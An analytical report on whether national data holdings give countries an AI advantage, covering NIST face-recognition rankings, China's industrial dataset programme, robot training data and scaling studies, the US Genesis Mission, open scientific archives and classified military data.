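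Chinese developers were strong from early on. Yitu led the 1:1 ranking in June 2018 for the second year in a row, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. A state research institute in Shenzhen was second, followed by two Russian developers and then the Chinese firm Megvii. By August 2020, seven of the top ten were Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*.

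The 1:N results were more mixed even in 2018. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported on 127 algorithms. Microsoft's was the best at ranking the right person first among 12 million people, failing in only 0.45% of searches. The order changed when NIST set a threshold that allowed a false match in only one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database. The Shenzhen institute then missed 10.7% of the people it should have found, Yitu 12.4% and Microsoft 15.8%. Megvii did much worse than the other Chinese developers on old photographs. When the two pictures were taken 18 years apart, it missed 11.1%, compared with 3.3% for Yitu and 1.6% for Microsoft.

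Grother and colleagues attributed the progress of those years to developers replacing their old techniques with convolutional neural networks, a kind of network suited to images. On the same set of photographs, the best algorithm of 2013 missed 4.1% and the best of 2018 missed 0.23%. At least 28 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of 2013. Some cut their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June 2018, which is hard to attribute to four more months of footage. Grother and colleagues did expect larger datasets to bring further gains.

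The top position in NIST's 1:N face recognition test changed repeatedly after 2020. The French company Idemia came first in March 2021 (Biometric Update's *Idemia’s facial recognition ranks first on NIST’s new 1:N leaderboard*). In April 2022, the Chinese firms SenseTime and CloudWalk led, followed by the American firm Paravision and Idemia (Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*). These results roughly support Harvard Magazine's claim that spring that Chinese companies dominated the rankings, but not its claim that Western ones had languished. SenseTime was still among the strongest in July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

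More recent leaders come from several countries. In October 2024 a start-up from Kazakhstan had the most accurate algorithm in four categories of the 1:1 test (Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics, image quality testing*). Kazakhstan has about 20 million people, so a developer evidently does not need a huge population under surveillance to reach the top. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it was first in most 1:N categories, including the search among 12 million people. The same month, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described shrinking gaps between vendors. In September an almost unknown American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to the top ranks of the 1:N test (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

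If Chinese police footage once gave its users a lead on these tests, rivals without it have since caught up, which suggests they found substitutes in other data or better methods. But Idemia supplies some 600 government bodies and may learn from their photographs, so it is an imperfect example of a firm without state data. The tests also rely mostly on mugshots and visa and border photographs. Accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Chinese firms may still be well ahead at recognising pedestrians in street video, where police footage should help most, but these rankings would hardly show it.

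### Why footage helps with faces and not with language

A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, called a template, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their templates are close enough. During training, the developer adjusts the network so that templates of one person move together and templates of different people move apart. This requires many pictures of each person, taken from different angles, in different light and with different expressions. Grother and colleagues note that early research used many images of roughly ten thousand people, and later work used about ten million people. Street cameras photograph the same residents day after day, and police identity records can supply the names, so together they are an excellent source of training data for this task.

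A language model, by contrast, needs text, and a video of a street crossing contains almost none. Models that also take in images could learn something from street video about how people and vehicles move, but a fixed camera records nearly the same scene all day, and public video is far more varied. Limited compute weakens the case for police video further, because a state that trained its general model on street footage would have to leave out some text. Other state data may be more useful. Medical records, for instance, contain written reasoning and outcomes, and China's newer plans for national datasets cover much more than camera footage.

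## China's national dataset programme and its industrial data

China's National Data Administration, a government agency created in 2023, runs a programme to build training datasets in industries from farming to banking. The agency's published totals sound enormous. The case that this data gives China an advantage in training is weak for general language models and much stronger for robots.

### The June 2026 plan

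The agency issued its current plan on 3 June 2026, after inviting comments on a draft in April. As Hoffman notes in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026), the plan covers 19 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare, public security and the social credit system. It adds five newer fields: low-altitude aviation (such as drones), robots, self-driving vehicles, ocean technology and biomanufacturing.

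*National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) lists the agency's goals for the end of 2028: datasets that have proved useful in real applications across key sectors, a series of showcase projects, a group of leading data companies and skilled workers, and a set of tools and standards. None of these goals includes a number, so it will be hard to tell whether the agency has met them.

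The plan groups the work into six actions. The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), describes them in more detail:

- Expanding supply. Each sector lists the data it holds and the data its developers need, then builds datasets for every stage of training. For robots, this includes recordings of physical interaction and the output of simulators.
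- Annotation, which means adding labels or explanations to raw data. Models do more of the routine labelling, and certified experts write material for fine-tuning and RL.
- Quality. National standards apply to formats and labels, and every region accepts the results of a single evaluation.
- Application. Developers feed the records that working AI products generate back into training.
- Management. A national platform catalogues the datasets, and officials work out who has the right to hold, use and sell data.
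- Value. Owners sell datasets on exchanges or borrow against them, and state-owned companies budget for buying data.

The draft also proposed widening fair use under copyright and regulating AI training flexibly. The consultancy Trivium China considered the final version less ambitious and suggested that officials are struggling with intellectual property in AI data (*NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious*, 2026).

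Under the official definition, a high-quality dataset must be ready for training and must improve a model's performance. According to Hoffman, the standards also require a "correct" viewpoint and forbid content that violates socialist core values. They rate specialist data from an organisation's internal systems as highly sensitive. Foreign rivals are least likely to have this data, but its owners also have the most reason to keep it from other Chinese developers.

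The national dataset platform opened for trial use on 29 April 2026. Officials describe it as "physically distributed but logically centralized", meaning that the data can stay on its owners' machines while the platform holds a common catalogue. Suppliers publish datasets there, developers search for them, and officials monitor progress. By 31 May, 516 certified organisations had joined and the platform had released 1,350 datasets, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). By late August it had released more than 1,700, according to JRJ's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026). The National Data Administration claimed more than 126,000 datasets nationwide by then, so the platform had released about one in 75 of them.

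The agency also has seven pilot cities for annotation: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong (Wu and Liu, 2026, *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*). By the end of June, the cities' annotation industry employed about 140,000 people and had labelled more than 119 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

### What a petabyte is worth

The national totals have grown quickly. The June 2025 figures come from Hoffman, the March 2026 figures from Xinhua, the June 2026 figures from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and the August figures from GDN Online (2026). The last column shows volume divided by the number of datasets.

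| Date | Datasets | Petabytes | Terabytes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

Between March and June 2026, the number of datasets rose by about 3% and their total volume by more than 60%. These totals alone don't show whether a few very large datasets were added, existing ones grew, or officials changed how they count.

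Volume is a poor guide to training value because some kinds of data take up far more space than others. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the 10 trillion tokens that Anthropic gave as a minimum for Claude Opus 5 would fit into about 0.04 petabytes. China's August total of 1,815 petabytes is some 45,000 times as large. But an hour of high-definition video takes roughly two gigabytes, about 40,000 times as much as a transcript of an hour's conversation, which takes about 50 kilobytes. China's total could therefore consist almost entirely of video, medical scans and sensor readings, with very little text.

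Xinhua puts the June total at 547 times the digital resources of the National Library of China, which implies that the library has just under three petabytes. A language model might well learn more from those three petabytes than from hundreds of petabytes of machine readings. The totals also don't show how much of the data is duplicated, whether other countries hold something equivalent, or how much any model improved after training on it. A researcher would need to know at least the improvement to estimate a compute multiplier.

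### The argument for an advantage

Chinese officials argue that the country's advantage starts with its many factories, hospitals, roads and shops where AI can be used. A company that deploys a model in a factory collects new records, trains the model on them, and then finds more uses for the improved version. Officials call this cycle a "data flywheel". Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said in May 2026 that companies should systematically collect data from production lines, equipment and quality inspections so that industry-specific models could learn how factories operate. The stated aim at a November meeting in Xiamen was to use China's many real-world settings to gain a data advantage, and to use that advantage to build better models and make industry more competitive (Qiu, 2026, *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*).

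The fullest American version of the argument is Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong starts from the many capable models that Chinese labs let anyone download. A factory can fine-tune a small one on its own production data, run it on modest hardware, and use the operating records to improve it. None of this needs the most advanced chips, so American export controls hardly slow it down. Luong argues that scraped or synthetic data cannot replace such records, and that no other country combines open models, factories, networks and subsidies on China's scale.

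Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where AI inspects products using images from high-definition cameras. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, and the factory saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The data was evidently useful, but the saving was modest, and a German or Japanese factory might have achieved the same with its own cameras. Luong predicts that such gains will compound but doesn't test this with an experiment.

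Hoffman, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, expects shared datasets to make the social credit system, city management and policing more effective, because police, courts, tax offices and market regulators currently keep separate records. State-supervised data exchanges log every transaction and must give data to the security services on demand. If Hoffman is right, the Chinese state will be better able to monitor and govern its population, but that doesn't imply that Chinese developers will get better general-purpose models.

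### Why Chinese labs are short of data

Chinese labs have trouble getting much of this data. In *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, Pierson and Wang of the New York Times report that departments and companies keep their data in silos, and that labs struggle to find enough useful data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck. According to Luong, who cites Tang, China's data security law also limits what apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers.

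Public records are only somewhat easier to obtain. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a national register of public data that opened for trial use in March 2025. Local governments decide which data to release first and set their own fees for commercial use, up to a maximum set by the central government. A developer who wants hospital or traffic records from the whole country may therefore have to deal with many local authorities. The central government has been trying to join up these records since 2015, the year of the plan to which Hoffman traces the phrase "physically distributed but logically centralized".

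The Chinese-language web is a poor substitute. Censors constantly delete pages, and annual campaigns to clean up online content remove more. Luong adds that some foreign data providers may block Chinese IP addresses. These losses affect Chinese labs more than foreign ones because Chinese-language material makes up 60–80% of the training data for most domestic models, according to the National Data Administration.

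Kevin Xu, who writes a newsletter on technology and China, visited most of China's leading labs in 2026 and concluded that the country has no data advantage in developing frontier models. In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) argues that these models learn mainly from the internet and from structured knowledge work, so China's large population and many factories don't help. A researcher told Xu's group that he loved Common Crawl, which American labs also use. Xu found no Chinese equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, the American companies that pay engineers, consultants and other professionals to produce and grade training material. One Chinese team had tried local vendors and stopped because the quality was poor. Xu thinks this shortage of good training material explains why some Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models.

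This evidence comes from conversations rather than measurements of a model, but it fits what Chinese officials say. The 140,000 people in the pilot cities suggest a large annotation industry, yet officials at the Xiamen meeting said the work must move from simple labels to the steps of a process, with experts deeply involved. They also said model companies used to ask whether data existed and now ask whether it is correct, sufficient and of high quality. Drawing boxes around cars doesn't qualify a student to annotate a mathematical proof, so the number of annotators is nearly as poor a guide to the data's value for training as the number of petabytes.

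Labs inside large companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi, however, can use data from the rest of the business. Xu considers Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's videos at least as good as what Apple and Google have. This gives these labs an advantage over smaller Chinese ones, though not obviously over Google, which has YouTube. Xu also expects the shortage of good vendors to be temporary, because the business is easy to enter and demand will attract companies to it.

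Some of the text that Chinese state institutions have curated is publicly available. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory created WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a large collection covering history, law, medicine, literature and other subjects that is meant to reflect "mainstream Chinese values". According to Pierson and Wang, versions also exist in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, and developers anywhere can download the collection free of charge. Analysts told them that Beijing wants foreign developers to build on Chinese data and so spread its views. An American lab that found WanJuan useful could train on it too, so the more widely China shares such collections, the less of an advantage they can give Chinese models.

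### What factories and robots record

Xu makes an exception for manufacturing and supply chains, because China has so much of both. This is the strongest part of the claim to a data advantage, because factory owners rarely publish their records and a model can't learn from the web how a particular production line behaves shortly before it fails.

Much of this data is narrow, however. Temperature readings, inspection photographs and repair histories help a model monitor the machines and products they came from, but may be worth little in a factory with different equipment. Competitors also have good reasons to hide their records from each other. The April draft encourages the leading company in each supply chain to open its datasets to the rest of its industry, which suggests many of these companies don't do so now.

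China's industrial robots also produce less useful data than one might expect from their number. Most of them are fixed machines built for a single purpose, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. A welding arm that repeats the same movement records very little that would help another robot pick up an unfamiliar cup.

A general-purpose robot usually runs on a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl in the sink" and the current position of the robot's joints, then outputs the next short series of movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings that pair a robot's camera images with its movements. Web video of people washing dishes doesn't record how hard they gripped the plate or exactly how each joint moved.

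The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026) lists datasets that developers want, including some for robotics. One developer wants first-person video of hands handling objects. Another wants gripper recordings with colour images, depth, force, position and time, along with labels for tasks and errors. A third wants human video, robot recordings and simulated data from factories, warehouses, homes, hotels and shops, with labels that are 99% accurate. These requests suggest that China does not yet have such datasets in usable form.

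Self-driving vehicles need similar data, which pairs images and distance measurements from the car's sensors with the driver's steering and braking. Cars can record this during ordinary journeys, so a carmaker with a large fleet can collect it cheaply. But most driving is uneventful, and a developer gains more from recordings of rare events, such as an accident or a child running into the street. Signs, road layouts and driving habits also vary by country, so Chinese recordings should help most on Chinese roads, and carmakers elsewhere can collect their own.

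No large fleet of robots is in use yet to supply training data, so the Chinese state pays people to produce it. El.kz reports more than 40 state-backed robot data centres, which record joint movement, speed, rotation, images, touch, pressure and force. In most of them, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset guides a robot through a task by remote control, and the system saves each movement with the matching camera and sensor data. The country's largest centre, in Beijing, covers 10,000 square metres and recreates 16 settings at full size, including factories, homes and elderly care homes, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025). Hou's *Domestic reboot* (2026) reports that nearly 200 human teachers and 100 humanoid robots there repeat tasks such as taking a medicine bottle from a cabinet and sorting parcels on a conveyor belt. A centre in Wuhan cost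 200 million yuan, or about $29 million (Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*, 2026).

If each of the Beijing robots recorded for four hours on 250 days a year, the centre would produce 100,000 hours of recordings annually, several times more than most published robot datasets contain. But many of those hours would show the same few tasks in the same rooms. Humanoid.guide's *Inside China's largest humanoid robot training centre* reports that robots trained there work about 70% as efficiently as skilled people at moving boxes and sorting parts. It warns that real homes vary much more than a demonstration room.

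### More hours, better robots

Several studies from 2026 suggest that these recordings improve robots, and that developers are still far from having enough. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe LingBot-VLA, which they trained on about 20,000 hours of remote-controlled work by nine types of two-armed robot. Its success rate rose steadily as they increased the training data from 3,000 hours to 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. They then fine-tuned it on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks and tested it on those tasks with four types of robot. It succeeded in 16.9% of attempts on average, compared with 13.0% for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Both rates are low, and LingBot-VLA's small lead may come from the model's design as well as its data.

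*EgoScale* (2026) tested video from cameras that people wore while working with their hands. Its experimenters trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that the prediction error closely followed a simple rule:

L = a − b log D

L is the error on recordings the model has not seen, D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Real robots also improved after further training on robot data. If the rule continues to hold, the ratio between two countries' datasets matters more than the difference in hours, and a country far ahead has to collect a very large amount of data to double its lead.

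*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) comes closest to testing whether compute can make up for missing recordings. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers with cameras attached. Its researchers trained a model of about five billion parameters on roughly 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and the error fell each time they added data. With the two smallest sets, the error began to rise during training because the model was memorising the examples, so more computing time on those sets would have made the model worse. Models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same 20,000 hours, differed less than models trained on different amounts of data. The researchers concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck.

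Two states with equal compute could therefore get quite different results in robotics if one had several times as many varied recordings. Language models differ because every developer can start with trillions of tokens from the web. Compute still matters in robotics, and Xiaomi's researchers stopped at 20,000 hours in this comparison because they had limited compute.

It is less clear whether China could keep such an advantage to itself. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world total according to MERICS, which should make robot recordings cheaper there. But Xiaomi gathered most of its data without robots, and a company in another country can buy handheld grippers and pay people to use them. Chinese companies also give away much of the advantage. The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have released datasets, Wu and colleagues published the trained LingBot-VLA model,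 and Xiaomi has promised to release its own model. A rival who downloads a trained model gets much of the benefit of the recordings without having them.

Better robot control is also very different from better general reasoning, though some Chinese scientists expect a connection. Luong cites the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, who argues that language models must interact with the physical world to understand how it works. If Poo is right, robot data could eventually help general models too, but the robot studies tested only whether machines handled objects better.

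### How far simulation can stand in

A developer without robots can also create demonstrations in software. A simulator calculates how a virtual arm, cup and table would move, and records every position and force without human labelling. *FetchMan* (2026) explains that handling objects is harder to simulate than driving or navigation because it requires precise physics. A small error in friction can make a virtual hand drop a plate, though it may hardly matter to a virtual car on a dry road. The paper adds that a robot also needs to see a wide variety of scenes.

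Simulated data has nevertheless done surprisingly well. *InternData-A1* (2025) compared a model pretrained only in simulation with Physical Intelligence's π0, whose pretraining data it treats as the strongest real-world dataset, and found that the two performed about equally. However, 49 of the tasks were in simulation, where the first model might be expected to do well, and only nine others tested real-world or long, dexterous work. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robot models on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, and the robots could then handle real objects without any real training examples. The paper argues that earlier attempts failed mainly because their simulations were too small and too uniform, and its data and software are publicly available.

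Real recordings and simulation also work well together. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds a virtual copy of a real room, varies it, and generates demonstrations in every version. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), a person steers a robot that exists only in model-generated video, and the system saves the movements and images as if they came from a real robot. Adding those recordings to real ones raised success rates on all four real-world tasks tested, for both robot models. The National Data Administration's April draft also recommends simulation and synthetic data where real recordings are scarce or expensive.

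Simulation therefore makes a lead in robot recordings less valuable, especially for simple tasks with solid objects. Cloth, cables and tightly fitting parts are harder to simulate, so real recordings of them should keep more of their value. Simulated demonstrations use part of a state's compute limit, but preparing real recordings also takes some compute. Xiaomi spent about two weeks using a model with 27 billion parameters to write descriptions for all 100,000 hours of recordings.

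## The Genesis Mission and classified data in the United States

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the American counterpart to China's dataset programme, by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to build a platform on which researchers can train AI models on federal scientific data. The department has 17 national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons, so its archives range from public files to files that very few people may read. A year later the mission had money, projects and a publicly demonstrated platform, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether the laboratories' data improves a model.

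### What the order set up

The order's text, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls the system the American Science and Security Platform. It is meant to join:

- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- datasets, including open, federally curated and proprietary ones, plus synthetic data made on the department's own machines;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning models trained on a broad body of data that researchers can adapt to many tasks;
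- AI agents and simulation programs;
- robotic laboratories and production tools.

Slides published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describe the result as a closed loop. A model might propose a new alloy, a simulation would check it, a robot would make and measure a sample, and the measurement would be added to the training data. If this works, the platform's value will come partly from producing new measurements quickly, and the stock of old ones will matter less.

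The department had 120 days to choose its first datasets and models and to plan how to add others. It had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, if it had the money.

### Money, projects and models

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for a science cloud, a consortium to build models, and datasets prepared for AI (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*). IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget. In July 2026 more than 15 federal agencies committed over $5 billion in awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

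Companies mostly offered computing. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia. Although the mission is built around unusual data, it is still short of compute. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, had said that the laboratories' computing capacity was insufficient and that the gap between what scientists could use and what they had was "massive", according to the American Institute of Physics.

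Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) introduces an interview Gil gave to the American Institute of Physics that month. In it, he described a vision of an "Internet of Science" and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

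The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the department's latest awards, which gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, including a virtual copy of a fusion device and software to run particle accelerators. These are research plans, and few depend on a secret archive.

The platform is harder to assess. The department showed it in a demonstration video on 22 July 2026, after several delays, and about 278 teams were to get access (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026)). In September the Department of Energy's main page on the programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still described the platform as under construction. Making existing datasets ready for AI also still required "a huge amount of effort", Gil told Wilkinson in November. According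 to the Livermore slides, this is partly because the data sits on supercomputers, office systems, commercial clouds and scientific instruments, and AI projects need quick access to controlled data without making their own copies.

That leaves the models. The department has named one general science model that it intends to produce, Genesis-Science-1, and no finished version appears to have been published by late November. It has also turned to outside developers for models that already exist. In May it chose Reflection AI, an American company that wants to publish the most advanced open-weight models in the country, to supply models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). (A model is open-weight when anyone can download its trained parameters.)

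In one of the October projects, a team led by the University of California San Diego plans to expand the database of RNA structures fivefold for model training. The team could train the same model on the database before and after the expansion, as a small test of how much the new measurements help.

### How exclusive the data is

The July announcement names many of the collections that agencies will contribute. These collections differ greatly in who can already use them. The last column below is a rough guide based on the agencies' usual practice.

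| Data | Planned use | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's archive of more than 150 petabytes from telescopes, satellites and landers | Astronomy, space weather, Earth science | Mostly anyone |
| Interior Department data on minerals, water and underground energy | Managing natural resources | Mostly anyone |
| Veterans' health records and genomes | Earlier detection of disease | Approved researchers |
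| Decades of records from the nuclear weapons programme | Testing and approving new materials | Cleared staff |

The largest collection, NASA's, is therefore one of the least exclusive. A Chinese astronomer can download most of what NASA has published, so the American advantage comes from the computers next to the archive and the people who know its quirks.

Genesis-Science-1 will also be an open-weight model. Arcee AI, an American company, will find the computing power, prepare the data and train the model, while laboratory scientists supply material and check the results, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The material may include experimental measurements, simulation output and logs of supercomputer runs. Arcee will also build "workbenches" that reproduce a research project in progress, with its old code, conflicting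 logs and failed attempts. These records are probably the most distinctive part of the training data, because scientific papers seldom describe failures in such detail.

But laboratory material can enter the project only after the department's release review, which presumably removes anything sensitive. Arcee will then publish the finished weights, which anyone, including a foreign laboratory, could download. The department chose this deliberately, since the Department of Energy (2026) describes the models as shared infrastructure for science and wants universities and companies to adapt them. Arcee argues that open weights let a laboratory run the model on its own machines, keep one version for years and avoid depending on an outside supplier.

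The programme also asks for data from outside the government, which it would have less need to do if the government's own archive were decisive. On its application site, the Department of Energy (2026) invites companies, universities and non-profit organisations to offer scientific text, code, worked examples and tasks for reinforcement learning. Applications go through five checks, including one on legal rights and handling, and applicants send only descriptions until the programme selects them. The first contributors had two weeks after the application deadline to deliver their data.

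Universities lead 168 of the first 278 funded projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Yet companies belong to more of the teams than any other kind of organisation, as Wilkinson reported in October. The executive order requires vetting of outside partners, agreements on the use of data and models, and compliance with classification and export rules, but it leaves the terms to the energy secretary. These terms matter because a company that uses what it learns from laboratory data in a commercial model could pass on the benefit to customers anywhere.

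Allies may also get access. In June 2026 the department and Japan agreed on a $1 billion information-sharing partnership, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Sharing with Japan would not necessarily help China, but any advantage would then belong to a group of countries.

### Two published archives, proteins and weather

The strongest evidence that publicly funded measurements can transform a scientific model comes from two archives that were open to everyone. The Protein Data Bank stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started it in 1971 with seven structures. Researchers usually measure a structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein or photographing frozen copies with an electron microscope, which can take months or years. American science agencies,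 including the Energy Department, pay for the archive's US branch, and journals generally require researchers to deposit the structures they publish.

AlphaFold 2, which Google's London-based DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from about 170,000 of these structures. The model predicts where a protein's atoms lie from its amino acid sequence and related sequences in public databases. The measured structures served as the correct answers during training. In that year's international prediction contest, AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as experiments.

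No quantity of web text could have replaced those measurements. The archive's American operators estimate that repeating them would cost around $20 billion. A state that had kept the structures secret might therefore have had an advantage in biology. But the archive was open, so DeepMind, a British company, could use it as easily as Brookhaven could. The University of Washington trained a similar model in 2021, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, later trained one called Protenix. DeepMind's competitors had the same structures, but DeepMind was first because it had a better method.

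It is less clear how much of the archive a developer needs. An academic team rebuilt AlphaFold as OpenFold and trained it on random samples of the structures. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, the model was nearly as accurate as with all of them. A rival with a small but varied share of the data might therefore have lost little accuracy. But the experiment overstates how well such a rival would have done, because OpenFold could still look up related sequences in the public databases and used a design that DeepMind had developed with the whole archive.

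Weather forecasting is a similar case involving a Chinese developer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments support, produces ERA5, an archive that anyone can download. Past observations are patchy, with many over Europe and few over the Pacific, so the centre combines them with a physical model of the atmosphere to reconstruct hourly global weather on a grid of about 31 kilometres.

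Huawei, the Chinese technology company, trained its model Pangu-Weather on 39 years of ERA5, from 1979 to 2017, and tested it on 2018. The model uses the state of the atmosphere at one moment to predict its state some hours later. Errors build up when the model runs on its own predictions, so Huawei trained four versions, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and chained them in as few steps as possible. A 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. Each version took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics chips. In five-day forecasts of a standard measure of air pressure patterns, Pangu-Weather's error was about 11% smaller than that of the centre's physical model, and it ran thousands of times faster.

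The European centre had spent decades building the archive and the forecasting system that Huawei beat. It then trained its own AI model, which entered regular service in 2025. Google and Nvidia had also trained models on ERA5. The weather services kept one advantage, because all these models need a good picture of today's weather to predict tomorrow's, and the services produce that picture from satellites, balloons and ground stations. A state would achieve little by closing its archive after rivals had copied it, but it could still hurt their forecasts by cutting off new observations.

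### What military data is good for

Rivals can't download classified data, as they can the protein and weather data. But it may not improve a model much. CSET's 2020 study of China's supposed data advantage in military AI gives several reasons for doubt, which apply equally to American data.

CSET argued that a country needs data prepared for a particular use, and that a large total is no substitute. Preparing data means storing it digitally, cleaning and converting it, labelling it, and fitting it to one task, such as detecting submarines. CSET also stressed that military data is specific to its setting. A model trained to find trucks in drone footage of a desert may miss them under trees, in snow or through a different camera. Newer methods might make large collections of real data less important, although CSET was unsure whether these methods would suit military needs.

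CSET found that commercial data transfers poorly to military uses. The reverse is probably also true, since sonar recordings won't teach a model law or programming. But general language models, which became important after CSET wrote, weaken its argument in one respect, because they can learn from unlabeled text and intelligence agencies hold a great deal of it. A million classified reports of 2,000 words each would be about 2.7 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with a frontier model's pretraining text but substantial for post-training, where it might make a model much better at writing or judging intelligence reports.

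Nuclear weapons data is probably the best case for a lasting advantage. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and China has carried out 45. A rival would have to explode bombs to collect such measurements, and no ally or company sells them. Under the White House's July plans, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons, would use this kind of record to speed up the design and testing of components, approve new materials with less manual work, and trace nuclear debris to its source. These uses are all narrow, and laboratories have already spent decades building the test results into simulation programs, so a model trained on the raw records may learn little that the simulations don't already contain.

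### Training on classified files

A model can use secret documents without being trained on them. If an analyst gives it a classified report to summarize, its parameters don't change. Governments already use models this way. In 2025, OpenAI's models were deployed on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the three US weapons laboratories. Training a model on the report would change its parameters, and it could then draw on the report's contents in later conversations with other people.

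The American military has trained narrow systems on its own data for years. Project Maven, which began in 2017, taught image-recognition models to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Training general models on military data is at an earlier stage. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The government would keep ownership of the data, and the Pentagon first wanted to see how well models did after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. No public result shows what training on classified data would add.

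Secrecy makes the data exclusive but also hard to use. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the military would have to treat a model trained on classified data as classified. Only cleared engineers could work on it, and the developer couldn't bring the resulting improvements to its public products. Different offices are also cleared to read different files, so a model trained on all the files might reveal a spy's name to someone cleared only for satellite images.

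An agency can avoid much of this by keeping the files in a database and letting the model search only the ones its user is allowed to read. If classified files helped as much as public datasets did in the look-up experiments by Fang and colleagues, a state could benefit from them with hardly any extra training.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine probably has the largest collection of recent combat footage outside Russia. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. At two gigabytes an hour, that would be about four petabytes, or 0.2% of the volume China claims for its industrial datasets, but it is surely more useful than those datasets for training a drone to recognise a camouflaged tank.

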